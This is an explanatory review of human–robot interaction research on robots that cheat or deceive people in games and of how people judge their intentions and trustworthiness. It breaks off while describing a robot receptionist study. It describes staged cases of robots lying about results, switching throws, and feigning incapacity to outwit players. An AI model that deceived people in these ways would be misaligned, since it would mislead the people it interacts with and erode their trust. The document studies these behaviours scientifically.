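# Robots that cheat: experiments on perceived intention, trust and who benefits

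## What it means for a robot to cheat, and how experiments stage it

Human–robot interaction (HRI) researchers study how people respond to robots they talk to, work beside or play against. Since 2010 they have run experiments in which a robot cheats a person at a game, or tells them something false, and measured whether people think the robot did it on purpose and whether they still trust it. Games suit these experiments because the rules are short, the players know them, and breaking them has an immediate, visible effect on who wins. In most of these experiments the robot cheats to win, and far fewer test a robot that bends the rules to the person's advantage. A separate line of work, which includes *Robot Presence and Human Honesty* by Hoffman, Forlizzi and colleagues and a doctoral thesis by Petisca, is about whether people cheat in front of robots.

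### Cheating, lying, deception and error

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates everything this section needs to define. Two players count together and each show a hand sign at the same moment. Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper, and paper beats rock.

Cheating is breaking a rule that both players have accepted, in a way that changes who wins or what someone gets. Suppose a robot shows rock, the person shows paper, and the robot then switches its hand to scissors and announces that it has won. This breaks the rule that players can't change a throw once they've made it. The person saw the switch, so they aren't deceived about what happened. Researchers call this an action cheat.

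Deception is behaviour designed to give someone a false belief, and some cheats depend on it. A laboratory at the University of Tokyo built a robot hand that wins every round of rock-paper-scissors. *Puny Humans* (2012), a short item from the New Hampshire radio station NHPR, called it a cheater. Another NHPR piece explained that a high-speed camera reads the angle of the person's wrist in a millisecond, so the hand can form the winning shape while seeming to choose at the same time as the person. Anyone who does not know about the camera will think the game is fair. A robot can also deceive without breaking a rule, for example by throwing rock four times running so that the person will expect a fifth.

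*Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (Sætra, 2021) defines lying as deception in words. A robot that says it will play rock and then plays paper has lied without cheating, because the rules don't forbid bluffing. A robot that announces a win after a round it lost has both lied and cheated, because the false statement changes the score. In the lecture slides *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, Hart, who helped run the 2010 rock-paper-scissors experiment at Yale, calls this a verbal cheat, in which the robot declares itself the winner after losing or tying but doesn't change its hand. A verbal cheat probably deceives no one, since both hands are in plain sight. Sætra counts an attempt as deception only if it succeeds, so on that view a false announcement that nobody believes is deceptive behaviour but not deception.

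An error is a wrong result that nobody designed. If a robot throws rock and its camera mistakes the player's paper for scissors, it will wrongly announce that it won, in the same words as a robot that cheats verbally. The difference lies in the program or in the person operating the robot. The player can't see either, so they have to guess whether the robot cheated, and much of the research is about how people make that guess.

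Published work does not always keep these terms apart. *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a systematic review by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, classifies the openly switched hand as deception. In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher proposes that a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people attach to such signals, and this serves some ulterior end of the robot or of a third party. A switched throw could meet that definition, but not one that requires a false belief. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026), for example, describes deception as a deliberate act to change someone's beliefs towards something known to be untrue. The definition affects how to interpret the results. Someone who watches a robot switch its hand learns that it breaks rules, but not that it hides things. If trust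 then falls, that is evidence of how people react to open rule-breaking, and it may be only weak evidence of how they react to finding out that a robot has fooled them.

### Who gains, and what the deception is about

When Shim (2013), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI*, surveyed the subject, nobody had yet proposed basic definitions of robot deception. The classification that came out of this work, which Jaeeun Shim developed with the roboticist Ronald Arkin, sorts cases along three dimensions:

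- **Target:** the robot deceives either a human or something nonhuman, such as an animal or another robot.
- **Goal:** the deception is self-oriented if it serves the deceiver, and other-oriented if it serves someone else.
- **Method:** the robot deceives through its body or through its behaviour.

Two options on each dimension give eight types. The method dimension is the least clear. A soft robot that takes on the colour of its background deceives with its body alone, and a false statement is plainly behaviour, but a misleading arm movement is arguably both.

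The dimension of goal did the most to broaden the subject, because several earlier definitions of deception had required the deceiver to benefit. Sætra quotes earlier work by Arkin and colleagues that treats deception as false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. *Acting Deceptively* (2016) discusses a game-theoretic definition in which the deceiver manipulates beliefs to take advantage of the resulting mistakes. Under either definition, a robot that misleads a patient purely for the patient's good is hardly deceiving. Once the definition allows the beneficiary to vary, an experimenter can keep the trick the same and change who benefits from it.

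A robot gains nothing from winning a round, so cheating "for the robot's benefit" can only mean cheating that favours the robot's side in the score. Danaher recommends asking of any robotic deception whose motives the robot's signals really serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Cyrano writes another man's love letters. In a laboratory, the signals always serve the experimenter's motives, whichever side the score favours.

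Economists classify lies more finely, by who gains and who loses. Erat and Gneezy's *White lies* (2012) compared lies that help another person at the liar's expense, lies that help both, and lies that enrich the liar at someone else's expense. *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?*, a later review with a new experiment, sets out all four combinations of gain and loss for the liar and the other person.

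| | The other person gains | The other person loses |
|---|---|---|
| **The liar gains** | Pareto white lie | Selfish black lie |
| **The liar loses** | Altruistic white lie | Spiteful black lie |

Erat and Gneezy found that many people were reluctant to tell even a "Pareto" white lie, the economists' term for one that leaves everyone better off. People seem to dislike lying itself, apart from its effect on anyone's payoff.

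In rock-paper-scissors, one player's win is the other's loss, so if only the score counts, a robot that misreports who won can tell only two of the lies in the table, the selfish black lie and the altruistic white lie. Pareto lies require a task in which both sides can do well, such as a lesson or a course of physiotherapy. Comparing a robot that cheats for itself in a game with one that lies for a patient's good therefore changes the kind of task as well as the beneficiary.

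Danaher sorts deceptions by what they are about. In external state deception the signal concerns something in the world outside the robot, as when a diagnostic robot misleads patients about their health to sell them treatment. In superficial state deception the robot suggests that it has a capacity or inner state which it lacks. In hidden state deception it conceals one that it has. Danaher's example, borrowed from earlier writers, is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera goes on recording. A rock-paper-scissors robot could do all three, by announcing a false result, by groaning with disappointment when it loses, and by reading the player's wrist with a camera nobody mentioned. (Some later summaries get the middle category wrong. Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, in *RoboLeaks*, gloss it as misrepresenting the robot's physical or surface states, which is not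 what Danaher means.)

Danaher thinks superficial state deception is mostly not deception. Nobody has direct access to anyone else's feelings, he argues, and outward behaviour is the best evidence there is, for people as much as for machines. If a robot's displays are consistent and complete enough, an observer is entitled to take them at face value. Danaher treats hidden state deception differently and calls it betrayal.

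Sætra objects that the two cannot be separated, because a robot that signals a trait it lacks also conceals the traits it has. A robot that holds its chin and seems to ponder a question hides that it could answer instantly, and one that fakes pain hides that it cannot feel pain. Sætra concludes that both are deception and can be betrayal.

The pondering robot is a good counterexample because it conceals a capacity, which is how Danaher defines the hidden kind. Faked empathy is a weaker counterexample because it conceals the absence of a capacity, while Danaher's definition requires that one be present. So the objection shows that the categories overlap, but not that they are the same.

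Sætra classifies deception by its effect on the person deceived. Deception is full when someone believes the robot is not a robot, and partial when they know it is one but cannot help reacting as if it were alive. Players in cheating experiments know they are facing a machine, so only partial deception is possible.

### Whether a robot can deceive at all

Several of the same researchers deny that robots deceive anyone. Sætra argues that a human being is always responsible for what a robot does, whether the producer, the distributor or the owner who deploys it. A robot may act, but a person is the author of the act, much as a person is behind the costume at a masquerade. This holds even when the robot is unpredictable, because someone chose to build a machine whose behaviour they could not predict. On this view, "robot deception" is shorthand for people deceiving others through a robot. Esposito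 and colleagues similarly write in *RoboLeaks* that robots cannot deceive in the human sense, though people can program them to behave in ways that mislead.

This argument is persuasive about who is to blame, but it does less to settle what a robot can do. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite even though the dog did the biting. Danaher leaves the question more open, arguing that even a simple algorithm has a goal in the thin sense of an output it works towards, and that a sophisticated robot might learn deceptive sub-goals that no designer gave it, although in many cases its goals will trace back to whoever built it.

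The dispute hardly matters for the experiments, because they measure people's perceptions of the robot. The experimenters decided in advance when it would cheat, and nobody claims it had plans of its own. Perceived intentionality is how far people judge that the robot acted on purpose. Perceived agency is how far they describe it as an actor with beliefs, desires or goals. Either can be high even when the robot has no intentions, just as people who watch a film of moving squares will say that one is running away from the other. Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) take this position in *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, citing Leila Takayama's argument that people's behaviour towards an entity depends on the agency they perceive in it, whatever its real status.

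People do seem to judge the robot as well as its makers. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie misreported how many items students had found in a scavenger hunt, which cost them a $20 prize. About 65% of the 40 students held Robovie at least somewhat morally accountable, and some accused it of lying or cheating. The students held it less accountable than a human but more accountable than a vending machine. Who gets blamed also depends on the kind of deception. In a study by Rosero et al. (2024), people attributed hidden state deception more to the designers than to the robot.

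### How an experiment runs

Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, used a design typical of the field. Eighty people each played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a NAO, a small humanoid robot. The robot opened every round with "Let's play!", raised and lowered its hand four times, made its throw and announced the result. It played the first ten rounds honestly. In the next ten, it did something unusual the first two times it lost. With one group it changed its hand to the winning gesture and declared victory. With a second group it swore, and with a third it insulted the player. With the control group it said it needed to stretch its hand, and opened and closed it. The robot played the last ten rounds normally, and the player then left the room and filled in a questionnaire.

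The honest rounds show the player that the robot knows the rules. Without them, a wrong result might look like incompetence. The hand-stretching interrupts the game without breaking any social norm, so interruption alone cannot explain a difference between that group and the cheated one. The normal rounds at the end separate the cheat from the questionnaire, so the answers reflect a lasting impression and not just the first surprise. The experimenters recorded the immediate reaction separately, by filming faces and counting the words people spoke to the robot.

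A person controlled the robot from a computer outside the room, a method that researchers call Wizard of Oz, after the man behind the curtain. Hart's slides mention that one of the co-authors drove the robot in the 2010 Yale experiment. With this method, researchers do not have to build a machine that can recognise hands quickly and reliably, and they can time the cheat exactly. Other studies use a fixed script, which works when the robot does not need to respond to what the person does. Even when the robot cheats openly, participants in a Wizard of Oz study are deceived, because they believe the robot is autonomous. Partly for this reason, sessions normally end with a debriefing in which the experimenters explain who operated the robot and that they had planned the cheating.

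Yasuda and colleagues used a between-subjects design, in which each person met only one version of the robot and the researchers compared the groups. This meant that meeting the cheating robot could not affect anyone's view of the swearing one. But people differ in temperament and talkativeness, and with 20 in a group, only a large effect will show up reliably against that variation.

In a within-subjects design, each person sees every version and acts as their own comparison. Ullman and colleagues combined this with a between-subjects design. They recruited 200 people online, kept 179 after exclusions, and showed each of them two videos of the board game Battleship. Some participants watched a human player and others watched a robot, but everyone saw one honest game and one dishonest game. The written rules said that no ship could move once the game had begun. In the dishonest game, the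 player moved a ship to avoid a hit and called the shot a miss. A divider hid this from the opponent but not from the viewers, so the viewers were rating a player that had cheated someone else.

Half the viewers saw the honest video first and half saw it second, so the order did not favour either version on average. But someone who has just watched a robot cheat may still view its honest game with suspicion. Seeing both versions also makes it fairly obvious what the researchers want to know, which can exaggerate the difference between the ratings.

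## Cheat or malfunction: how people tell them apart

A player who hears a robot claim a round it has just lost can conclude that the robot is cheating or that it is malfunctioning. This conclusion affects what the experimenters measure afterwards. A player who blames the camera will doubt the robot's competence but has no reason to doubt its honesty, while a player who thinks it cheated may doubt its honesty but still think it sees very well. If the only question is how much they trust the robot, both may give it the same low rating.

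Terada and Ito (2011), in *HAI for Deceiving People* (HAI stands for human–agent interaction), describe this choice using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's terms. People usually take the design stance towards a machine, assuming that it follows fixed rules and works as built. They take the intentional stance towards a person, predicting behaviour from what the person seems to believe and want. When a prediction fails, either stance can offer an explanation. Under the design stance, the observer misunderstood the mechanism, or the mechanism has broken. Under the intentional stance, the other party may have been hiding what they wanted. In Terada and Ito's example, a buyer pays for goods that never arrive. The buyer can suspect a swindle or a fault in the payment or delivery system, because the facts fit both.

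Terada and Ito suspect that people explain a robot's surprising behavior by its intentions only when they can't explain it by a breakdown or by their own misunderstanding of how the robot works. If so, people will call something cheating only when it is hard to explain as a malfunction. Answers that Winkle and colleagues collected in 2021 fit this idea. According to a review by Esposito and colleagues, people who said that robots making humanlike conversation were not deceptive often gave the reason that the robot was a machine.

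### The Yale experiment

*No Fair!! An Interaction with a Cheating Robot* (2010), by Elaine Short, Justin Hart, Michelle Vu and Brian Scassellati, compared two ways of cheating that led to the same false result. Nico, a robot with a humanoid upper body, played 20-round games of rock-paper-scissors. It played fairly with the control group and announced every result correctly. With each of the other two groups, it cheated in three rounds that it had lost or tied. One group saw a verbal cheat, in which Nico falsely declared itself the winner. The other saw an action cheat, in which Nico also moved its hand before making the same false claim.

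Esposito and colleagues put the sample at 73 university students, or about 24 per group if the groups were equal. After the game, the students answered a questionnaire that Yasuda and colleagues later reused. They first described the robot's behaviour, said whether anything about it had seemed unusual, and judged how well it had played. They then filled in rating scales for traits such as honesty and fairness. This order matters because the students had to describe what had happened in their own words before they saw any scale.

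Students who had watched Nico change its hand typically called it cheating. They described it with active verbs, which present the robot as acting on purpose, and saw a deliberately unscrupulous act planned by a robot that wanted to win. Students who had only heard the false claim more often put it down to a design flaw, a mistake or a classification error. Some people in each group probably took the other view. According to Terada and Ito, Short and colleagues had predicted that people would take the verbal cheat for a recognition error and the action cheat for deception. This prediction makes the result more convincing than a pattern noticed afterwards would be.

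Esposito and colleagues reported that both cheating robots were more engaging than the fair one. Hart, summarising the experiment in lecture slides, noted that the control group was bored but reported higher engagement only for the action cheat, so the evidence that the verbal cheat increased engagement is probably weaker. Students were also much more likely to attribute negative character traits to Nico when they clearly identified its behaviour as cheating. Hart told the Yale Daily News that they grew angry and blamed the robot.

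Ullman and colleagues report that students in both cheating groups rated the game as less fair and honest than the control group did. If the verbal cheat looked like a malfunction, it seems odd that it reduced honesty ratings. Perhaps a minority who suspected cheating lowered the average. Or perhaps people use "honest" loosely, for anything that gives true results, as a shopper might call a badly adjusted set of scales dishonest. Either way, a low honesty rating alone is poor evidence that someone thinks a robot cheated.

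Terada and Ito reported that the verbal cheat also led people to attribute mental states to the robot more than fair play did. This is easier to explain if "mistake" is distinguished from "malfunction", which summaries of the experiment tend to conflate. A player who says "its camera is broken" is describing a machine, while one who says "it thought I played scissors" is attributing a false belief to the robot without accusing it of anything. So people can treat a robot as if it had a mind and still think it made an honest mistake.

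In Yasuda and colleagues' experiment, where a NAO robot changed its losing hand twice, two coders sorted players' facial expressions into amusement, anger, confusion and surprise. Players whom the robot swore at or insulted were more often amused, while those it cheated more often showed anger, confusion or surprise. Anger suggests that a player saw a cheat, and confusion suggests that a player had not yet decided whether it was a cheat or a malfunction. But Yasuda and colleagues pooled these three emotions in the comparison, so it does not separate anger from confusion. Their robot also never made a false claim without moving its hand, so the experiment could not compare that kind of cheat with changing a hand.

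### Why the moving hand looks deliberate

The two cheats in the Yale experiment differed in one way, but the robot's moving hand gives players several kinds of evidence that it meant to cheat. The movement removes an excuse, its timing is suspicious, and it visibly depends on what the player did. Imagining variants of the game helps to separate these kinds of evidence, and later experiments tested a few of those variants.

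People know that machines misread images, which could fully explain a verbal cheat but not an action cheat. If a robot throws rock and mistakes the player's paper for scissors, it has no reason to change its throw, because rock already beats scissors. It needs to switch to scissors only if it has recognised the paper. The same is true after a tie. An action cheat is therefore evidence that the robot read the player's throw correctly, and a player can see this without knowing anything about computer vision.

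A faulty motor could also move the robot's hand, but only one of the two other signs it could land on wins. If each is equally likely, three accidents in a row would all produce the winning sign only one time in eight.

People may excuse the verbal cheat because they think the robot misread their throw. A variant of the experiment could remove that excuse by having the robot say, "You played paper, I played rock, I win." This would show that the robot saw the throw, so the player would have to decide whether it was cheating or didn't know the rules. Earlier rounds with correct results would make ignorance unlikely. If bad vision is the reason people excuse the verbal cheat, they should call this version cheating much more often. The scavenger-hunt experiment with the robot Robovie gives some reason to expect this, since some students accused the robot of lying or cheating after it misreported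 their score and denied them a prize. Robovie made a false statement without any suspicious movement, although the money may have made the students less forgiving.

In the action cheat, the robot changes its hand after both players have thrown, when an honest player has nothing left to do. A false announcement comes at the same point as a true one, so its timing doesn't suggest that anything is wrong.

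The University of Tokyo's robot hand is a useful variant because it uses a high-speed camera to respond to the player's move in every round, with a delay too short to notice. Nico adjusted its throw in only three rounds, and players noticed. An opponent who has not heard about the Tokyo hand's camera sees only a robot that keeps winning. Its winning record would eventually reveal the cheating, since a fair opponent wins a third of rounds and would win ten in a row about once in 59,000 attempts, but a player could not detect it in a single round. A robot's response to the player's move counts as evidence of cheating only if the player can see the response, which requires a noticeable delay.

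The opposite variant keeps the suspicious moment but removes the sensitivity. Yasuda and colleagues' control robot came close when it opened and closed its hand after losing. Players reacted with much less emotion than they did to the cheat, but the robot had given them an innocent explanation before its hand moved by saying it needed to stretch. An unexplained twitch that left the result unchanged would be a cleaner test.

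People often took the verbal cheat's three false announcements for mistakes, even though each one gave the robot the round. A robot whose "errors" always favour it ought to arouse suspicion, even if it never moves its hand.

Some arithmetic shows why this was reasonable. Suppose a player throws each sign equally often and a faulty camera makes every misreading equally likely. The camera can misread each of the three signs in two ways, and two of these six errors turn a loss or a tie into a false win for the robot. Three errors will therefore all be false wins one time in 27. A robot designed to claim false wins does so every time, so this pattern is 27 times as likely from a cheating robot as from one with a faulty camera.

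How strongly this points to cheating depends on what the player believed at the start. Suppose the player thought a university robot was 100 times as likely to have a bad camera as to have been built to cheat. After three false wins, the bad camera is still nearly four times as likely. After five, the evidence favors cheating by 243 to 1, which makes it the more likely explanation. Players don't do this sum during a game, but it gives a testable prediction. They should become less inclined to blame a malfunction as one-sided errors pile up, but not if the same number of errors fall both ways.

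Errors that always favour the robot could still come from a fault. For example, a loose connection could sometimes play the robot's victory line at the wrong time without anyone intending it. The action cheat is much harder to explain as a fault, because the fault would also have to produce the winning sign.

Litoiu, Ullman, Kim and Scassellati (2015) varied what a robot gained by changing its hand. In Yasuda and colleagues' account, the robot cheated to win, to lose, to tie from a winning position, or to tie from a losing one. People were more likely to see it as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other condition, including when it turned a loss into a tie, which also improved its result. The robot's visible response to the player's throw should not by itself produce this difference, because every change depended on that throw. So the robot's gain matters, but gaining a tie seems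 to have less effect than gaining a win. The study measured perceived agency, however, and a player may think a robot that changes its hand to lose is faulty or generous without thinking it any less able to act.

A whack-a-mole game run by Vázquez and colleagues in 2011 offers indirect support. A robot announced who had won each round, and in one mode it quietly awarded close rounds to whoever had lost most often. The robot gained nothing from this. Esposito and colleagues report that, among the 24 students, those who were more suspicious after this mode also agreed more strongly that the robot was malfunctioning. This fits the idea that people assume a malfunction when they notice something wrong but can't see how the robot benefits. The finding is only a correlation in a small group, and it suggests that a questionnaire item on "suspicion" may measure worries about broken equipment as well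 as dishonesty.

The Yale result probably arose mostly because players could no longer blame the robot's camera. Any player can rule out a camera error after a single round, whereas a pattern of gain takes many rounds to establish. Gain matters because, once it is clear that the robot saw the throw and responded to it, the player can infer the purpose of the response from the result.

### Surprise without a broken rule

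The surprising act in the Yale experiment also broke the rules, so the experiment can't show whether people suspect a robot of trickery only when they see it break a rule. Kazunori Terada and Akira Ito, at Gifu University in Japan, tested a surprise that broke no rules. In their 2010 experiment, 20 people met a robot that moved more slowly than it could and then suddenly sped up. The participants rated three statements: that the robot had outwitted them, that it moved regularly, and that its motion was predictable. Esposito and colleagues report that the sudden speed made people feel more outwitted and made the robot's motion seem less predictable.

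Terada and Ito (2011), in *Can Humans Be Deceived by a Robot?*, used this kind of trick in the Japanese children's game Daruma-san ga Koronda. One player turns away and chants the game's name while the others creep closer, then turns round and catches anyone still moving. The chanter may go at any speed, and a sudden fast chant is a normal tactic. The robot tried to make people believe that it was unintelligent and could not chant or move quickly. When it then did so, people felt that it had deceived them.

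The robot deceived people without cheating. It gave them a false belief about what it could do so that it could use the hidden ability later. In Danaher's terms, this was hidden state deception. The result suggests that people can think a robot is playing a trick without seeing it break a rule.

Surprise alone may not make people feel that a robot has outwitted them. If a robot carrying boxes suddenly sped up, people would probably suspect a malfunction and try to switch it off. In a contest, the same burst of speed helps the robot win, so Terada and Ito's robot, much like Nico, combined surprise with gain. An experiment could separate the two by having the robot start fast and then unexpectedly slow down, which would be just as surprising but would help the human player. If people still felt outwitted, surprise would explain their reaction to the original robot. If they instead thought the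 robot was running out of battery, the explanation would be its gain.

The wording of the ratings is another reason for caution. The Yale students used the word "cheating" unprompted, whereas people in the 2010 Gifu experiment were asked how far they agreed that the robot had outwitted them, which suggested the idea to them. Being outwitted is also different from being cheated, since a chess player who walks into a trap has been outwitted but has no grounds for complaint. The Gifu experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people will see cunning in a surprising robot, but much weaker evidence that they will think it dishonest.

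Terada and Ito (2012), in *An Interaction Model based on fixedness and deviation*, later proposed that people see intention in a robot when it behaves regularly enough to create an expectation and then breaks it. A robot that always does the same thing looks like a mechanism. One that behaves at random does not seem to have intentions either, because assuming them does not help anyone predict what it will do. Terada and Ito compare this to the boy who cried wolf, since a liar needs a record of honesty to deceive anyone. Nico's three cheats in 20 rounds fit their proposal well.

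This account agrees with the arithmetic above, in which more false wins make cheating more likely, once we consider the direction of the errors. A robot that misreported half its rounds would have no regular pattern left to break. If the errors went in both directions, they would be noise and point to a fault. But if they all favored the robot, they would form a new pattern, and the simplest way to predict the next error would be to assume that the robot is trying to win.

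How humanlike the robot looks may also matter. Nico had a face, whereas *Scammed By Robots*, by Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, examined whether people would see deliberate collusion in two simple robots with no human form. A robot's movement can also change how people regard it when there is no agreed rule to break. In a 2015 experiment by Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, a robot moved to mislead people about which target it was heading for. The 12 people who judged it rated it as more of an adversary afterwards, and Esposito and colleagues report that trust in it fell.

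## How perceived intention is measured

Researchers infer whether a player thinks a robot cheated on purpose from what the player says during the game, writes afterwards or marks on a rating scale. All of these can change for reasons unrelated to intention. Besides perceived intention and agency, a player's response may reflect how good the robot seems at working things out (intelligence) or how absorbing the game is (engagement). These often go together, but most people would call a chess program intelligent without supposing that it wants anything, and a wind-up toy can absorb a child who knows it is clockwork.

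### What players say and write

In the Yale experiment, one sign that students perceived intention was their use of active verbs for Nico. A student who writes "it changed its hand" is describing something the robot did, while "the result was wrong" describes only the outcome.

But active verbs don't always imply a purpose, as in "the robot froze" or "the kettle boiled". The action cheat also gave students a movement to describe, and people naturally describe movement with active verbs, whatever caused it. Some of the difference between the two cheats could come from that extra movement. A fairer comparison would use a robot that moves its hand just as much without cheating, or would count only verbs that imply a purpose, such as "tricked" and "rigged". The verb measure is decent evidence that students saw the robot as the source of what happened, but weaker evidence that they thought it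 meant to cheat.

Short and colleagues also counted the words that players spoke to the robot. Yasuda and colleagues refined this measure by leaving out the "rock, paper, scissors" chant and, to correct for some people talking much more than others, dividing the words a player spoke in the two rounds with unusual behaviour by all the words they spoke in the game. Someone who talked evenly throughout a 30-round game would score about 7%. But a player who spoke only one word all game would score 100% if it came after a cheat.

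The bigger problem is that people speak for many reasons. A false result invites a correction in a way that an insult or a stretch doesn't, and people also swear at printers without seeing them as agents. Yasuda and colleagues treat talking as a sign of social engagement, and social engagement as a cue that the player sees an agent. The first step seems reasonable, but the second needs separate evidence, so a word count mainly measures engagement.

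Written answers can measure perceived intention more directly. Yasuda and colleagues had two coders read each player's answers and decide whether the player treated the robot as an agent ("cute and full of tricks"), attributed beliefs, intentions or desires to it ("rigged the game in his own favor"), or described it as feeling something. The coders did not know which robot the player had met. Their agreement was 0.91 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

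A high kappa means that the coders applied the same rules, but the rules could still be too coarse. One category covered beliefs, intentions and desires together, so "It thought I played scissors" would count the same as "it wanted to win", although the first describes an honest mistake and the second a motive for cheating. The blinding was also probably imperfect, because a player who writes that the robot rigged the game largely reveals their group to the coder.

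There are also philosophical reasons to doubt that people's words show how they view a robot. *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (Datteri, 2025) discusses the claim that someone can attribute a belief to a robot without thinking that it really has beliefs. A driver who says the satnav "thinks we're in the river" is probably doing this. An earlier version, *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024), adds that people can attribute a mental state without putting it into words, and that they may describe the same robot very differently depending on how a researcher elicits the description. So a player who privately concluded that the robot cheated, but wrote only "fun game", would wrongly count as having seen no intention. Coded answers are better for comparing groups who answered the same questions than for estimating how many people think a robot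 has a mind.

### Rating a human and a robot that cheat at Battleship

Researchers can ask participants for numerical ratings to avoid having to interpret their words. Ullman and colleagues did this with videos of a Battleship player who either followed the rules or moved a ship to dodge a hit. Of the 179 online viewers they kept, 87 watched a human player and 92 watched a Nao robot. Both players were called Kevin and won in every video, so who won can't explain the difference in ratings between honest and dishonest players.

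After each video, the viewers rated Kevin from 1 to 7 on six qualities. Ullman and colleagues averaged fairness, honesty and trustworthiness into one score and intelligence and cleverness into another, and kept intentionality as a separate score.

| Mean rating (1–7) | Human, honest | Human, cheating | Robot, honest | Robot, cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.38 | 1.88 | 5.63 | 2.36 |
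| Intelligence | 4.68 | 4.48 | 4.95 | 5.22 |
| Intentionality | 5.02 | 5.81 | 4.91 | 5.29 |

Trustworthiness ratings fell sharply for both players, as Ullman and colleagues had predicted. They also predicted that viewers would find the robot less intelligent and less intentional than the human, but this was wrong. Viewers rated the robot as more intelligent overall, and cheating raised the robot's intelligence score and lowered the human's. These changes were small, but the difference in direction was statistically significant (p = .01). The published statistics imply that the robot's rise was just large enough to be significant by itself, while the human's fall was not.

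Nobody saw both players, and Ullman and colleagues suggest that people judged each against what they expected of its kind. A score of 5.22 might mean "very bright for a robot", so it doesn't show that viewers thought the robot was smarter than a person. Moving a ship would then be impressive for a robot but rather stupid for a human. Novelty could also have raised the robot's score, and Ullman and colleagues thought a study with repeated interactions might separate its effect. Half of the intelligence score was also a rating of cleverness, which people readily attribute to anyone who pulls off a trick. Viewers could therefore have given the robot a higher score without changing their minds about whether robots have intentions.

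The intentionality rating was meant to measure that more directly. With cheating, it rose by 0.79 for the human and 0.38 for the robot. Across both players, the rise was clearly significant (p < .001), so cheating did make the player seem more intentional. Whether it did so more for the human is less certain. The test for a difference between the two rises, called an interaction test, gave p = .09, above the usual significance threshold of .05. The same figures imply a 95% confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.89 points for how much more the human's rating rose than the robot's, a range that includes both zero and differences larger than the robot's entire rise.

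Ullman and colleagues thought the intentionality item might have confused people, and the honest human's score supports this. He obviously put pegs in the Battleship grid on purpose, so if viewers had understood the item as "Did Kevin act on purpose?", he should have scored close to 7, but he got 5.02. Some viewers may have been rating how purposeful Kevin seemed in general, or how much of a schemer he was. The researchers can't check this with only one item. The trustworthiness and intelligence scores each combined several ratings, so the researchers could confirm that those ratings were correlated.

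Because viewers rated the cheating robot as less intentional and more trustworthy than the cheating human, Ullman and colleagues also suggested that viewers held it less accountable. The data only weakly support this. The cheating robot scored 0.48 points higher than the cheating human on trustworthiness, but the honest robot also scored 0.25 points higher than the honest human. Cheating lowered the human's rating by 3.50 points and the robot's by 3.27, a difference well within chance (p = .47). On intentionality, the two cheating players differed by 0.52 points, which is borderline significant if tested alone, but the interaction doesn't establish whether cheating contributed to that difference.

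Even a clear difference would not have shown that people are lenient towards robots, because nobody asked the viewers about blame or responsibility. People can think an act was fully intentional and still excuse it, as when a toddler throws a plate. The scavenger-hunt experiment reported by Live Science is better evidence of leniency, because the students there judged the robot's accountability directly and rated it lower than a human's.

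### Why a bad act may seem more intentional

Intentionality ratings may have risen because viewers saw Kevin break a rule to avoid a hit and inferred that Kevin wanted to win. The ratings could also have risen because cheating is wrong, even if viewers learned nothing about Kevin's goals.

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories that differed by one word. In both, the chairman of a company approves a new program purely for profit. He knows the program will also harm the environment in one story and help it in the other, and in both he doesn't care about this effect. Among people who read the harm story, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read the help story said he did not help it intentionally.

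This is the side-effect effect, also called the Knobe effect. Knobe repeated the experiment with a lieutenant who wants to take a hill and does not care what happens to his soldiers. When his order put them in the line of fire, 77% of readers said he put them there intentionally. When it took them out of the line of fire, 70% said he did not do so intentionally. Across both experiments, blame for the bad effects averaged 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6, while praise for the good ones averaged 1.4. The more praise or blame readers gave, the more likely they were to call the effect intentional (correlation .53). Knobe suggests that the asymmetry may arise because people are more willing to blame than to praise.

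Ullman and colleagues noticed that their result resembles this. If they are right, an intentionality rating is partly a moral judgement, and people would rate a cheating robot as more intentional than an honest one even if they attributed the same goals to both.

The comparison with Knobe's effect is imperfect, because his effect concerns side effects that nobody was aiming at, while moving the ship was the purpose of the cheat. When someone acts to bring about a result, the act is usually clearly intentional, so moral disapproval has less influence on the judgment. Disapproval can matter more with a robot, because it might sway a viewer who is unsure whether the robot cheated or malfunctioned.

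The human's intentionality score rose by 0.79 when he cheated, about twice as much as the robot's. That rise is still hard to explain without something like Knobe's effect, because viewers already know that a man has goals and acts on them. Perhaps the cheat made his purpose more obvious than an ordinary turn did. But if disapproval caused part of his rise, it probably caused part of the robot's too.

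Whether people apply this asymmetry to a robot seems to depend on what it looks like. *You Did That on Purpose!* compared a human, a humanoid robot and an android, which is a robot built to look like a real person. The Knobe effect appeared for the human and the android but not for the humanoid. Ullman and colleagues' robot, Nao, is a humanoid, so if the moral reading is right, the rise should be bigger for their human than for Nao. They found a difference in that direction, but the interaction was not significant, so the result is weak evidence, though it doesn't contradict the moral reading.

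The same worry applies to the finding by Litoiu and colleagues that a robot seems more like an agent when it cheats to win than when it cheats to lose. Cheating to win suggests a clearer goal, and it is also worse for the player. An experiment could partly separate these two factors by telling players beforehand that the robot is supposed to let them win. A switch to a losing throw would then serve a clear goal without harming the player. If people called it just as intentional as a switch to a winning throw, their disapproval of cheating could not be the main explanation.

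### A robot receptionist that lies

Kneer (2020), in *Can a robot lie?*, asked about blame directly and reached nearly the opposite conclusion to the one Ullman and colleagues suggested. Kneer recruited 399 people online and analysed the answers of the 333 who passed the checks. Participants read about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel. Some were told that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot that can make its own decisions. A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he says she is not in the hotel. This is false in half the stories and accidentally true in the rest, because the manager has gone out without Ken knowing.

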